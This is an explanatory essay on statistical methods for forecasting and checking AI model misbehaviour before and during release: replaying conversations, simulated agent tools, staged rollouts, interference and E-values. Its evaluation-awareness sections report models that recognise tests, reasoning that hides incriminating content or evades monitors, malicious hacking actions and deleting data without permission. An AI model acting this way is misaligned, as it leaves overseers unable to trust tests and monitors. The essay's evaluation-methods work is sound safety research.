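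An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 found no new faults. A fault that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues allowed for up to ten such faults, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. They could therefore rule out new faults more common than 1 in 35,000, assuming that the audit always finds a fault that appears at least ten times. The limit would mean little if the audit could overlook a fault that appears a hundred times.

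### Did the environment change, or the conversations?

The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low. The simulation may have failed to reproduce the real product, or people may have talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these explanations by having it replay its own conversations:

environment error = r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)

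conversation error = r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)

forecast error = r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = environment error × conversation error

The environment error is measured by comparing simulated and real answers by the same model in the same period of use, so the main difference is the environment. The conversation error is measured by comparing two simulations that differ only in whose conversations GPT-5.4 continued.

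Suppose GPT-5.4's real rate of misbehavior is 20 per 100,000, but its simulated rate is 10 when it replays its own conversations and 15 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is only 25% too low. Because two large errors can partly cancel, a forecast can look more accurate than the simulation behind it.

Most of the error in the least accurate forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since corrected. The model's weights were the same in both sets of software, as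 with the serving faults at Anthropic.

A company can estimate the environment error before release by replaying the old model's own conversations. GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 simulated answers, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same method would have lowered the forecast for help with non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real rate of 11.4. Predictions of whether a rate will rise or fall depend less on such corrections, because they compare two simulated rates, and any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out.

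The rate of a typical misbehaviour also varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. This suggests that a team should replay its most recent conversations. But Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments during each deployment confound this analysis. Replaying messages from different weeks under one fixed prompt would help separate changes in the conversations from changes in the prompt.

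### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. A team usually can't rebuild everything an agent had access to months earlier, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

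OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated ending to a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of it. A stronger judge might still have spotted the difference. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, which is more useful evidence, though OpenAI says the rates only just agreed within the error bars.

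OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra therefore had 53% fewer flags, though allowing for chance, the reduction could be very roughly 30% to 70%.

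Some of this improvement may be measurement error. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having the monitor judge the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI also notes that its staff's coding tasks differ from customers' work, so the result does not directly measure safety outside the company.

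### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness can differ between testing and real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test tasks, the test will show a rate of 1%. A later model that behaves the same in real use but recognises 90% of the test tasks will show a rate of 0.2% and look five times safer.

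Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify complete exchanges as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make the tests recognizable. Most of the misclassified real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

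The models' reasoning followed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight, such as what a grader might want, in 62% to 76% of tests for scheming and cheating but in 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rate was again close to the real one.

These simulations were an easy case, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues a conversation that an older one began. When GPT-6 Astra did this with simulated tools, 9.6% of its runs showed awareness of a test, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks. This is reassuring if the models write down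 their suspicions, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

Awareness of being tested was much more common in some traditional tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

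A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the exercise overstates the risk. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their limits, so a model that believes its targets are fake could still harm real systems.

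Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have shown signs of recognising tests. In October 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relayed a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course, which is a large extrapolation. Awareness may also become harder to measure, because GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

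### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations anonymously. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 of these chats.

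Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see private conversations or a model's full reasoning. For dishonesty and similar misbehaviour, forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.1 when the grader didn't have the reasoning and 2.5 when it did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

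An auditor using this method could tell a fault that affects one answer in 300 from one that affects one in 30,000. The method is too coarse to measure most changes between releases, which were smaller than 2.44-fold for most of the harmful content in the study. Its main advantage is that anyone can give the same messages to models from different companies. However, WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT's models, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Williams and colleagues also have not tested whether public chats can predict how agents behave.

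### What old conversations cannot contain

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so its absence would prove little. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day.

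Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. If a team replays conversations about weapons at 100 times their normal frequency, for example, it can count each failure among them as a hundredth of a failure. This makes rare failures much easier to measure, but only if they occur in conversations that the team already knows are risky.

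Past traffic also lacks uses that did not exist when it was recorded. Someone who knows that a model can't manage a bank account won't ask it to, so the logs contain no such request on which to test a more capable successor. New tools, world events and the time of year also change what people ask for. Williams and colleagues say their results for the GPT-5 series should not be read as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

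Replaying a single answer can't show how people respond to it. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour don't include ordinary flattery, the fault in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, although one covers answers that reinforce delusions. Even a grader that checked for flattery would assess only one answer at a time and miss any harm that builds up over many conversations.

Simulated users can fill some of these gaps. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on AI-generated customers, who react to each answer and can make requests that are missing from the logs. But these customers write much more than real ones. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22.4% of conversations, compared with 89.0% for real customers. Across four versions of one agent, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions,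 unrelated scores would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

Nubank therefore uses the simulation to choose versions for live A/B tests, not to forecast failure rates. In one case, a promising replacement model failed at looking up information 35.2% of the time in simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Nubank improved the replacement's prompt and then tested it on real customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

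## What can a staged rollout reveal, and how should it be designed?

Nubank used simulated customers to help choose which version of its agent to try, but only the live test showed how real customers reacted. Most companies release live systems in stages. Each stage happens at a different time, with different users and monitoring, so results from different stages are hard to compare.

### How a worse version can win a rollout

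Suppose a company's service handles 100,000 sessions a day. On day one, the company uses the new version for 1% of sessions, and a network fault causes many failures in both versions. On day two, the fault is gone, and the company raises the new version's share to 50%.

| | Old version: sessions | Old version: failures | New version: sessions | New version: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 99,000 | 4,950 (5%) | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
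| Day two | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 50,000 | 750 (1.5%) |
| Both days | 149,000 | 5,450 (3.7%) | 51,000 | 810 (1.6%) |

The new version failed more often on both days, but its pooled failure rate was less than half the old version's. This is Simpson's paradox again, with the day as the confounder. About 98% of the new version's sessions were on the good day, compared with a third of the old version's. A before-and-after comparison is just as misleading, because the failure rate across all sessions fell from 5% to 1.25% as the new version spread.

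The remedy is to assign versions at random within each stage, keep a concurrent control (a group that uses the old version over the same period), and compare the versions within each stage before combining the results. Compared this way, the new version is 1 percentage point worse on day one and 0.5 points worse on day two. Both days had the same number of sessions, so it is 0.75 points worse on average.

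Many analysts would instead weight each day's result by its precision. The standard error is about 0.75 points on day one, when only 1,000 sessions used the new version, and 0.07 points on day two. The weighted estimate of the harm is 0.50 points, because day two gets over 99% of the weight. This estimate is better if the harm is the same every day, but it hides the problem if the new version handles network faults badly.

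Assignment has to stay random as the rollout moves from one stage to the next. A simple way to do this is to give each user a permanent random number between 0 and 1. At a 10% stage, everyone with a number below 0.10 gets the new version, and at 25% everyone below 0.25 does. Nobody switches back to the old version, and each stage is itself a randomised test. The company should also keep counting people in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they later leave or change their settings. Otherwise, if a version drives away unhappy users in the first stage, its users will seem content in the second.

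Keeping 5% of users on the old version for a few more weeks after everyone else moves to the new one would preserve a control group with little downside. At day two's failure rates, 5,000 sessions a day on the old version would be enough to show the half-point harm at more than three standard errors within one day.

### Changing one suspected factor at a time

A concurrent control shows whether the new version is worse in a given stage, but not why the gap between versions differs from one stage to another. If a company moves from English-speaking businesses to Japanese consumers and quintuples the traffic in the same week, it can't tell which change mattered. It could separate them like this, with random assignment inside every group:

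| Stage | Who can get the new version | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of English-speaking business customers | The version itself |
| 2 | The same, plus 5% of English-speaking consumers | Kind of customer |
| 3 | The same, plus 5% of Japanese-speaking consumers | Language |
| 4 | 25% of all three groups | Share of traffic |

Earlier groups keep running when a new one joins, so they can serve as a comparison. Suppose the new version does badly among Japanese speakers, who join in stage 3. If its results among English speakers, who joined earlier, don't change that week, a general problem that week is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be something other than language, since Japanese speakers may also use the system at different hours and for different tasks.

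This approach is slow, and it can miss problems that occur only when two factors are combined. A company that controls both factors can instead assign combinations of them at random. Claude Code's length limit, for example, arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. Four randomly assigned groups (old or new model, with or without the limit) would have shown the effect of each change and whether either made the other's effect worse.

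### When one user's version affects another's

Comparing versions within a stage also assumes no interference, which occurs when one user's outcome depends on which version other users receive. Raising the share of users who get the new version can expose interference, because the gap in outcomes between the two groups may change.

*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a case at LinkedIn, which releases a new feature to 1% of members, then 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The feature improved the information that advertisers use to choose which members see their ads. While few members had it, those members were easier to target and saw more ads than the others. As more members got it, they competed for the same advertising budgets, and the gap shrank. An estimate from an early stage would therefore have overstated the effect of releasing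 the feature to everyone.

A shrinking gap could also be chance, so Han and colleagues devised a test. The version that LinkedIn uses by default compares two stages:

1. Find the users who had the new version in both stages and those who had the old version in both.
2. Pair each user of the new version with a similar user of the old one, going only by characteristics that the versions can't affect. (Random pairs also work but make the test less sensitive.)
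3. Calculate the gap in outcomes within each pair at each stage. The test statistic is the change in the average gap from one stage to the other, ignoring its sign.
4. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap its results between the two stages. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
5. Count the shuffles that give a change at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

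For example, if 3 of 199 shuffles match or exceed the real change, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. This works because, without interference, a pair's gap should be about the same in either stage, so swapping the stages should make no difference. Han and colleagues compared the advertising feature's 10% and 25% stages on two measures and found strong evidence of interference on both.

The test assumes that one stage's effects don't carry over into the next, and that outside events shift everyone's outcomes by the same amount. The network fault in the invented rollout breaks the second assumption. It added 4 points to the old version's failure rate and 4.5 to the new version's, so the gap between them changed even though nobody affected anybody else. With enough data, the test would wrongly indicate interference. A small p-value is therefore a reason to investigate. After the 25% stage, LinkedIn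 ranks experiments by p-value to decide which ones most need a scarce, slower test that splits the advertising market into two separate halves.

Han and colleagues also offer a test that allows outside events to affect people differently. It checks whether a user's outcome changes more when more of that user's contacts get the new version, but it detected interference less often than the default test in simulations on a real network of 1,657 college students.

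### Load on shared servers

Users of AI systems share servers, which is an obvious source of interference. Suppose a new version makes fewer mistakes but needs more computation per request. As more users receive it, queues lengthen and requests time out for users of both versions.

| Share on the new version | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Failures, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
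| 0% | 2.00% | – | 2.00% |
| 25% | 2.25% | 1.75% | 2.125% |
| 50% | 3.00% | 2.50% | 2.75% |
| 100% | – | 5.50% | 5.50% |

In these invented figures, the new version's failure rate is half a percentage point lower at every stage that has a control group, yet giving it to everyone nearly triples the failure rate. LinkedIn's default test would not detect the problem, because the gap between the two groups never changes. The extra load raises both groups' failure rates equally, so the data look the same as they would if failures had risen that week for an unrelated reason.

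A rise in failures among people who still have the old version can be a sign that the new version is overloading the servers both groups share. To rule out an unrelated problem in the same week, the company could run only the old version on a separate pool of servers, with the normal load per server, and send a random set of users there. If failures stay at 2% in that pool but reach 3% among old-version users on the shared servers, the new version's load is the likely cause.

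### Estimating the effect on everyone

The company would ideally learn about the 5.5% before it reaches 100%. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, show how to estimate it from the early stages. Write F(x) for the average outcome across all users when a random share x has the new version. The quantity the company wants is

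total effect = F(1) − F(0)

The method fits a curve to the values of F measured so far and extends it to x = 1. A straight line through the results at 0% and 50% predicts a failure rate of 3.5% at full release. That is too low, because the load grows faster than the share. A quadratic curve, which can bend, needs a third measurement. Passing it through 0%, 25% and 50% gives

F(1) = 3 × F(0) − 8 × F(0.25) + 6 × F(0.5) = 6 − 17 + 16.5 = 5.5%

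which is exactly right, because the invented figures follow a quadratic. The large multipliers are the weakness of the method. If chance raised the measured rate at 25% by just 0.1 points, the forecast would fall by 0.8 points. More complicated curves need more stages and magnify errors further, so Cortez and colleagues advise erring towards simple ones.

Their estimator is unbiased only under assumptions that shared servers may violate.

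| Assumption | How shared servers could break it |
|---|---|
| A simple curve of known complexity describes F | Queues may stay short until the servers are full and then grow suddenly |
| The effects don't change over time | Engineers add capacity, or users learn to avoid busy hours |
| Each person affects only a few others (needed for a precise estimate) | Everyone on a server affects everyone else |

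The method can account for outside events by subtracting changes among people the new version hasn't affected. On shared servers, the load affects everyone, so there is no such group and the company again needs the separate pool.

Sudden jumps in interference are the hardest problem. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023) point out in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* that if interference begins only when 51% of users have the new version, a rollout that stops at 50% cannot reveal it. For servers, engineers can often find the threshold more directly by sending artificial traffic to a spare machine until it slows down.

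Boyarsky and colleagues also suggest a way to choose between rival explanations of interference. An analyst leaves out each stage in turn, fits each explanation to the remaining stages, predicts the omitted one, and keeps the explanation with the smallest average error. In simulations, this method picked the wrong explanation 12.6% of the time when the treated share rose to 50% in five equal steps, compared with 81.2% when it was 50% throughout. Varying the share therefore helps a great deal in choosing between explanations, but only among those the analyst has included.

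### How fast to expand, and how long to wait

The schedule that gives the most precise estimate can differ from the safest one. Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, study treatments that nobody can withdraw once they have begun, such as a public health programme. If the treatment affects only the current period, the best share to treat in period t of T is close to

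(2t − 1) / 2T

For five periods this means 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. When effects carry over into later periods, the best schedule starts lower and ends higher. LinkedIn's schedule of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% is much more cautious. The formula minimises statistical error but does not account for the harm a bad version would do to people, so it suits a late stage of a release better than the first.

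Each stage must also last long enough for its effects to appear. Claude Code's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a half-hour canary could not have caught it. Rapid expansion can also hide slower harms. Suppose a company gives a new version to 1,000 users for two weeks and then to 50,000. On the first day of the larger stage, 98% of the new version's users have only just received it. If the harm takes a week to develop, its rate will appear to fall sharply just as the company expands. Comparing people by how long they have had the version, with controls observed over the same dates, avoids this error.

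### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule fixes in advance which results will lead a company to expand, hold or withdraw. Without one, a team that keeps checking will eventually see a result that looks significant. If two versions are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team tests the accumulated data at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%.

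The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold evenly among the planned checks, so a team that will look five times requires a p-value below 0.01 each time. Other methods remain valid however often a team looks and whenever it stops. Han and colleagues note that their interference test is not one of these, because it assumes that the number of stages is fixed beforehand. If a company reruns the test after each stage and stops at the first small p-value, that p-value is not valid.

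False alarms matter less than missed harm when stopping has few downsides. A company might reasonably pause a release on weak evidence of harm and require stronger evidence before expanding it. Many teams instead expand unless they find a significant problem. On day one of the invented rollout, a version that was truly 1 point worse would have passed that test about three times in four, because 1,000 sessions are too few to detect the difference reliably. Catching it four times in five would take about 4,500 sessions, or between four and five days at 1%.

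A better rule is to expand only when the data rule out a harm larger than some agreed limit, say 0.5 points. The day-one estimate was a harm of 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the company should have waited. This rule delays expansion after a small, uninformative stage, which the usual rule would count as a pass.

### Reusing a trial for the next version

Companies update models faster than anyone can run long trials. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to use a finished trial to bound the effect of a later version that nobody has tried. The paper considers tools such as sepsis alerts, in a trial where some hospitals are randomly assigned a model and others receive none.

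Suppose the trial model alerts staff when a patient's risk score is above 60. If an update alerts only above 70, the trial contains relevant outcomes for every patient. Patients above 70 got alerts in the trial, those between 60 and 70 went without alerts in the control hospitals, and those below 60 never triggered one. An update that alerts above 50 would add alerts for patients with scores between 50 and 60, none of whom triggered one in the trial. If 10% of patients fall in that range, their survival rate under the update could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the limits on overall survival will be at least 10 percentage points apart.

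The method also has to account for doctors' trust in the model, since they may ignore a correct alert from a model that often raises false alarms. Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same output, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes, and that when a model raises no alert, its accuracy makes no difference to outcomes. A trial with two or more models can test both assumptions on patients for whom the models gave the same output. If those patients did worse with the more accurate model, the first assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trials of several models that differ in which patients they flag.

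Their simulation shows why accuracy alone is a poor reason to release an update. Under the probabilities they assumed, one update predicts disease correctly for 62.5% of patients, and 48% of patients survive. A second update is correct for 47.5%, but 71% survive because it flags people whom doctors would otherwise overlook. The method correctly favoured the second update, using data from a simulated trial of 5,000 patients that included neither update.

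Nobody has yet shown that this works with a real trial. It is also better suited to models with few possible outputs. A chatbot's new version will almost never repeat the old version's answer word for word, so someone would have to decide which answers count as equivalent.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is now releasing in stages an AI system from Nolla Health that can issue a first prescription for a topical acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system picks from a short list of creams, so it has few possible outputs. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) relaxes certain state rules for the company for 12 months and says that this is not an endorsement. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor's oversight loosens in three stages.

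If nobody sees any harm, the 3/n rule used for cars without a fatal crash gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm of about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500, but each stage tests something different.

| Patients | Doctor's role | What a clean record describes | Upper limit from this stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The AI and the doctor together | 3% |
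| Next 400 | Reviews each decision afterwards | The AI alone, for harms that a review can reveal | 0.75% |
| All later ones | Checks a weekly sample | The AI alone, among the patients sampled | 3 / number sampled |

The 0.6% therefore combines 100 patients whom a doctor protected with 400 who had no such protection. Based on those 400 alone, the limit for the AI working without a doctor is 0.75%. A more useful figure from the first stage would be how often the doctor changed or rejected the AI's choice, since that measures the AI's errors before they reach patients.

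These limits also assume that the doctor notices every harm. If the review catches only half of them, each limit doubles, to 6% after the first 100 patients and 1.5% for the next 400. Missing half is quite possible, because a doctor reading a record may not learn that a cream later burned someone's skin, or that the rash was never acne.

The change at the 500th patient could easily make the AI seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the AI makes a mistake with 2% of patients and treats 1,000 a month. A doctor who reviews every case will find about 20 mistakes, while one who reviews a random tenth will find about two. The number of recorded mistakes falls by 90%, even though the AI performs as before. Reporting mistakes per case reviewed fixes this, provided the sample is random.

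Some measurement should stay the same from the first patient to the last. For example, Nolla could send every patient the same questions after two and eight weeks, and also send them to similar patients whom doctors treat online over the same months. The doctors' patients would be a concurrent but non-randomised control group. The agreement already provides for reporting, statistical validation and outside auditors, who could check the results.

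Utah's other prescribing pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, has a similar structure. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is a good choice, because 250 safe renewals of a blood pressure drug show little about a diabetes drug. If all 250 renewals in a class were safe, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe renewals in that class would be about 1.2%.

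In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The law firm adds that the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. These ratings are encouraging, but they rest on comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions, so they would miss a harm that both the AI and the clinician failed to foresee.

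### Should gradual release count as evidence of safety?

One response to models that recognise tests is to treat gradual release as a formal part of the case that a model is safe. The argument for this is strong, though it has limits. A gradual release observes the model in real use, so nobody has to design a test that looks real. Companies already try models on their own staff and early customers, so the extra work would mainly be deciding beforehand what to measure and which results would stop the release.

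Small stages also limit harm, even when the company learns little from them. Suppose a new version causes serious harm in one session out of 10,000. At 1% of the invented service's traffic, ten days of use would cause one such harm on average, compared with 100 at full release. This helps the company only if someone notices the harm and withdraws the version.

On the same figures, there is a 37% chance that ten days at 1% would pass without any such harm. Even if no such harm occurred in those 10,000 sessions, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which means 30 serious harms a day at full release. A harm that takes months to develop may not appear in any stage, and rolling back cannot undo a death or recover stolen data.

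A staged rollout can also miss behaviour that an agent rarely has the opportunity to show. If an agent can only read files in the early stages, those stages can't show what it would do with permission to delete files or spend money. Good behaviour with few permissions is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with many, so each new permission needs its own small stage. ChatGPT's April 2025 update also showed that use by real people can't reveal a fault the company isn't measuring.

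Gradual release provides good evidence about failures that are fairly common, quick to appear and reversible. If the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible, it can't replace testing and safeguards before anyone uses the system, because even the first failure may be unacceptable.

Early users bear the risk while later ones get most of the benefit. Utah's agreement gives patients some protection by barring Nolla from excluding liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Most people in a software canary don't know they are in one. Using volunteers avoids this problem, but they often differ from other users. For risky releases, a company could invite a wide range of people, explain the risk, and assign versions at random among those who agree. This would make the comparison fair, avoid unwitting test subjects, and let the company check how closely the people who agreed resemble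 those who declined.

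## How strong must a hidden factor be to overturn a result?

Companies often have to evaluate releases that they did not randomise, because people chose their own version or everyone switched on the same day. An unrecorded factor may then explain the result. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that factor would have to be to do so. It can't show whether such a factor exists, but people who know the product can judge whether one that strong is likely.

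### Cornfield's argument about smoking

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Sceptics replied that some unmeasured trait, X, might both cause lung cancer and make people more likely to smoke. Researchers could not settle the matter by randomly assigning people to smoke. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors answered the sceptics in a paper later reprinted as *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 2009).

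Suppose smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and smokers get more of it only because more of them have a hidden factor, X. Even if X caused every case, it would have to be nine times as common among smokers to give them nine times as much lung cancer. If some people without X also got lung cancer, the ratio would have to be even higher. So if 10% of non-smokers had X, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it.

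*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that heavy smokers had about 60 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain all of that difference, a hidden trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, which is impossible if more than one non-smoker in 60 has it. Nobody could name a plausible trait that was so much more common among heavy smokers. The case that smoking causes lung cancer also drew on animal experiments and on the way risk rose with the amount smoked.

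### The bounding factor

Cornfield's argument concerned a single trait that a person either has or lacks. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended it to any number of hidden factors with any number of levels. Their method describes the strength of a hidden factor with two risk ratios. For a simple yes-or-no factor that raises the failure rate, these are:

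- a, how many times as common the factor is among users of the version that seems worse
- b, how many times as often people with the factor have a failure, compared with people without it who use the same version

The factor can inflate the ratio between the two versions' failure rates by at most

B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

To see why, suppose the versions are equally good. A share p of one group has the factor, and a share a × p of the other. The ratio of their failure rates is then

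(1 + a × p × (b − 1)) / (1 + p × (b − 1))

This ratio grows with p, but p can't exceed 1/a, because at that point everyone in the other group has the factor. Putting p = 1/a into the expression gives B.

In the invented rollout with experts and novices, the old version failed on 8.4% of tasks and the new one on 4.8%, so the old version seemed to fail 1.75 times as often. Novices were four times as common among its users (80% against 20%), and they failed up to five times as often as experts. B is therefore (4 × 5)/(4 + 5 − 1), or 2.5. Dividing 1.75 by 2.5 gives 0.7, so the old version's true failure rate could be as low as 0.7 times the new one's. The true ratio, for the same mix of users, was 0.82 (8.4% against 10.2%), which is above that lower limit. A company that suspected this imbalance could have calculated that the new version might be worse.

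### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a single number, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that would let a hidden factor explain a result away if a and b were equal. Call that strength E and the observed risk ratio RR. Setting B equal to RR gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2 × RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

(The other solution is below 1, which is too small to be a or b.) For RR = 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A factor with a smaller a needs a larger b to overturn the result, and vice versa.

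| a, for an observed ratio of 2 | Smallest b that explains the result away |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | No value is large enough |
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.5 |

The first row is Cornfield's argument again, since a factor has to be at least as unevenly spread as the result it explains.

For a ratio below 1, we divide 1 by the ratio before using the formula. In one study that VanderWeele and Ding discuss, women who breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, so the inverted ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.4. Odds ratios are close to risk ratios only when the outcome is rare. For outcomes that affect 15% of people or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (2025) recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before using the formula.

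VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. For the ovarian cancer result, this E-value is 1.8. Another study linked breastfeeding to a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia. Its p-value was smaller than the one for ovarian cancer, but its E-values were only 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the interval. The leukaemia result was therefore less likely than the ovarian cancer result to be due to chance, but more likely to be due to a hidden factor.

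AI companies have so much data that they can detect differences small enough for a weak hidden factor to explain. If one version fails on 5% of tasks and another on 4.8%, a million conversations with each would practically rule out chance. Yet the E-value is only about 1.25, so a slight difference in who uses each version could produce the whole gap.

Before a release, the claim is often that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the observed failure rates are equal, the E-value is 1, which is no help. The company can instead calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to hide a harm it cares about. For a 20% increase in failures, putting 1.2 into the formula gives 1.7, and a factor that weak is a concern in most products.

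### A driverless-car result

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a ratio of 0.18. The inverse of that ratio is 5.6, which gives an E-value of 10.6. At the less favourable end of the interval, a 79% reduction, the E-value is 9.0. To explain the whole reduction, a hidden driving condition would need to make injury crashes roughly ten times as likely per mile and be about ten times as common in human driving as in Waymo's.

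Waymo (2023) names road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation as conditions to account for. Waymo's late-night driving biases the comparison against it, and its benchmark already adjusts for freeways and for the districts where it drives most. Speed is a more plausible confounder, because Waymo may drive a much larger share of its miles on slow streets. But if injury crashes are three times as common per mile on faster streets, b is 3 and B is below 3 however the miles are split, so Waymo would still have at least 46% fewer injury crashes.

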